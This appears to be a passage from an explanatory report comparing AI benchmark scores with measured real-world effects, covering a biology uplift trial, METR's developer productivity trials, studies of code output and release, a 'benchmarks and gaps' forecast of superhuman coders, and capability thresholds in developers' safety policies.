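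Partial progress suggests that AI helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but the steps aren't independent evidence, because someone who completes an early step is more likely to reach the later ones. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI with expert-level test scores can make a beginner perform like an expert.

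### Developers with and without AI

METR's trial of programmers gave an even more surprising result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real jobs from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 jobs. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but AI had increased their time by 19%.

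This result conflicts less with the models' test scores than it seems. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about one hour. The jobs took two hours on average, but METR's earlier comparison suggests that an outsider might need 5 to 18 times as long as someone who knows the code. Measured by how long they would take an outsider, many of the jobs were therefore far beyond the models' horizon. That explains why AI couldn't do the jobs alone. But the developers were free to ignore it, so it probably slowed them down because they misjudged when it would help.

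METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The table shows how AI changed the time a job took, so negative numbers mean developers were faster with AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

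METR considers the later figures very weak evidence and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some jobs for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one job had taken.

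The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had avoided submitting jobs that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. He had also left out large, open-ended jobs, where AI might have saved more time.

### From more code to more software

A company can measure output over a longer period than a trial can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. The measure was the number of accepted *pull requests*, or proposed changes to the shared code, per engineer. The firm put no limit on AI use, so He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound on what to expect elsewhere.

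Developers' monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of this rise would have happened anyway. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change in colleagues' output over the same months, and their main estimate was that AI increased output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average increases of 14% and 18%. Neither was clearly distinguishable from zero, though these methods may understate a benefit that grows with practice.

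Goodhart's law is a worry here because management had turned the measure into a target. Developers don't seem to have used the simplest trick, splitting work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often, which suggests that quality hadn't collapsed. However, *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites data on 22,000 developers in which bugs and incidents grew several times faster than output.

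In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, developers saved 180% more batches of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more versions of their software. In four app stores, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not.

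The gap between 180% and 30% is slightly exaggerated. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work unsupervised, because those agents can't release software themselves. Without those agents, the 180% figure falls to 140%, which is still far above 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the loss by human work at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for extra reviewing. To see how strong this limit is, suppose that code and human effort count equally at one stage. The standard formula is then

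output = (½ × code<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × effort<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

where both inputs start at 1 and the exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%, unless people also do more reviewing or AI takes over some of it.

### Why scores and outcomes differ

One explanation is that the models lack abilities that the tests don't measure. In the biology trial, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. If missing abilities are the main problem, outcomes should improve only when new models acquire them.

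Alternatively, people and firms may need time to learn how to use what already exists. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the estimated gain rose from a factor of 1.51 after three months of AI use to 1.99 after nine. The models also improved over those months, so practice may not explain the whole increase. In the biology trial, people who used AI more were no more successful at cell culture, which is some evidence against a simple benefit from practice.

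Tests also tend to use clean tasks. A biology benchmark supplies precise questions written by experts, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Similarly, in code, He et al. found a 44% gain in repositories started since 2022 but only a 12% gain in older ones, which was not statistically significant. METR's first trial used large, mature projects, which may be why its result was so much worse than the company's. Benchmark scores seem to predict outcomes better when the outcome study uses the same kind of work as the benchmark. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, 2026) reports that AI roughly doubled people's speed at reproducing published research, the task tested by the saturated benchmark CORE-Bench. The true gain is probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without AI ran out of time.

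Finally, the evidence is old by the time people read it. The biology trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, after several stronger models had come out. The change from +19% to −18% among METR's original developers could reflect stronger models, although the selection of jobs could also have produced it.

All four explanations are probably partly true, and repeating a trial is the best way to separate them. If today's models greatly helped a new group of beginners with the same laboratory tasks, that would point to old models or missing abilities as the earlier obstacle. If today's models helped only people with months of practice, learning would be the more likely obstacle.

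### The case that benchmarks foreshadow use

In AI Digest's survey for 2025, the median forecasts were close on most benchmarks, but the leading companies' revenue grew to nearly twice the forecast. In this case, commercial growth was greater than the benchmark scores suggested, so people who dismissed rising scores as irrelevant to business would have forecast badly.

Adoption has also been fast. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, programmers in the United States were writing about a third of new software functions with AI support by the end of 2024. In a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues, over 70% of developers reported using AI every day. METR also had trouble recruiting because developers turned down paid work to keep using AI, which suggests they find it useful.

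The timing also fits, as Demirer and colleagues found that the effects on coding grew with each generation of tools and followed the launches of major models. Epoch AI studied changes to OpenAI's Codex software from April 2025 to June 2026 and found that on a small but growing share of working days, one contributor produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided. This is only suggestive, because AI models made the time estimates and a project run by an AI developer is hardly typical. However, a study by He and colleagues could not confirm a link with particular models. When they tested an imaginary release in August 2025, its apparent effect was as large as those of the real releases.

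Revenue and adoption show that customers want AI, but both can grow much faster than what customers produce with it. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7. A big rise in coding scores is therefore a good sign that programmers will buy the new model, but a poor guide to how much more software they will release.

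### Benchmarks and gaps

A forecaster can also start from the date when models master a benchmark and add time for everything the benchmark leaves out. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used this "benchmarks and gaps" method in *Timelines Forecast*, part of the AI Futures Project's work on when AI will automate programming at AI companies. They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task that a company's best engineer can, 30 times faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers.

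They started with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and counted it as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours. A logistic curve fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026. They then listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. The table gives the median estimates of Lifland and of two professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch.

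| Gap | What AI must also be able to do | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish projects that take people about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in code of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | Work from a vague description without ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 2 |
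| Specialisation | Do the exact work of an AI company | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do it 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents as engineers | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | Close gaps that nobody has listed | 5.5 | 14.7 |

A simulation draws a length for each gap and adds the lengths together. It then shortens the total because partly automated research should speed up later progress, and subtracts a little more because companies have better models internally than they release. In April 2025, Lifland's median date was December 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2032.

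The method is weakest where it relies on judgement instead of measurement. Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better data for the time horizon and for cost and speed than for the other gaps. Simply adding the medians gives 42.5 months for Lifland and 74.6 for FutureSearch. The two gaps with better data account for only about one month of the roughly 32-month difference, so almost all the disagreement comes from the gaps with the least evidence. Lifland's 80% range for the feedback gap ran from 0.8 to 45 months.

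The total is also sensitive to the assumption that AI will speed up its own development. Lifland and Jurkovic later found a programming error that had exaggerated this effect and moved the median date by about nine months. Other changes in May 2025 had already moved Lifland's median to March 2030.

Even the starting date is harder to observe than it sounds. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's pass-or-fail results, lists success rates of 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's pass mark is not the 1.5 that the forecast requires, so the 97% rate does not show that Opus 4.6 has saturated the benchmark by the forecast's standard.

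The method's main advantage is that it turns a vague doubt about a benchmark into separate, testable claims. For example, RE-Bench lets agents check their scores while they work, and they did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. An evaluator could remove that feedback and see how far scores fall. If they hardly fell, that would justify assigning fewer months to the feedback gap, regardless of the other gaps.

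### Milestones that trigger safety measures

A developer with a safety policy can't wait for the kind of evidence a randomised trial gives, so it often begins with a test that is easier than the dangerous task. As with any easy milestone, a failure is more informative than a pass, because a model that passes might be dangerous or might only be good at the test.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could substantially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. It therefore added stricter security and filters against such uses. The test results had shifted the burden of proof, so the safeguards applied until someone could show they were unnecessary.

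The biology trial shows how hard that would be. The small benefit it found for beginners is reassuring, but it could not rule out a 2.6-fold increase in success on a typical task, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. A developer that used the trial to justify removing safeguards from a newer model would be assuming that AI models and their users had not improved since the trial.

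Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research is a sustained doubling in the speed of research progress, rather than a benchmark score. The RE-Bench results suggest that a score would work badly, because a 90% threshold on the pass-or-fail version would have separated two successive Claude models with little indication that research itself had changed. Faster coding doesn't necessarily double the speed of research either. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, research becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Requiring the doubling to be sustained prevents one lucky discovery from triggering the policy.

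The drawback is that research speed is hard to measure. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered how wrong developers' estimates had been in METR's first trial. More computing power or more staff could also speed up research without any contribution from AI. And a company needs months of data to know that a doubling has lasted, during which the AI systems responsible will already be in use. A safety policy that uses this threshold therefore also needs earlier warning signs, such as benchmark scores.
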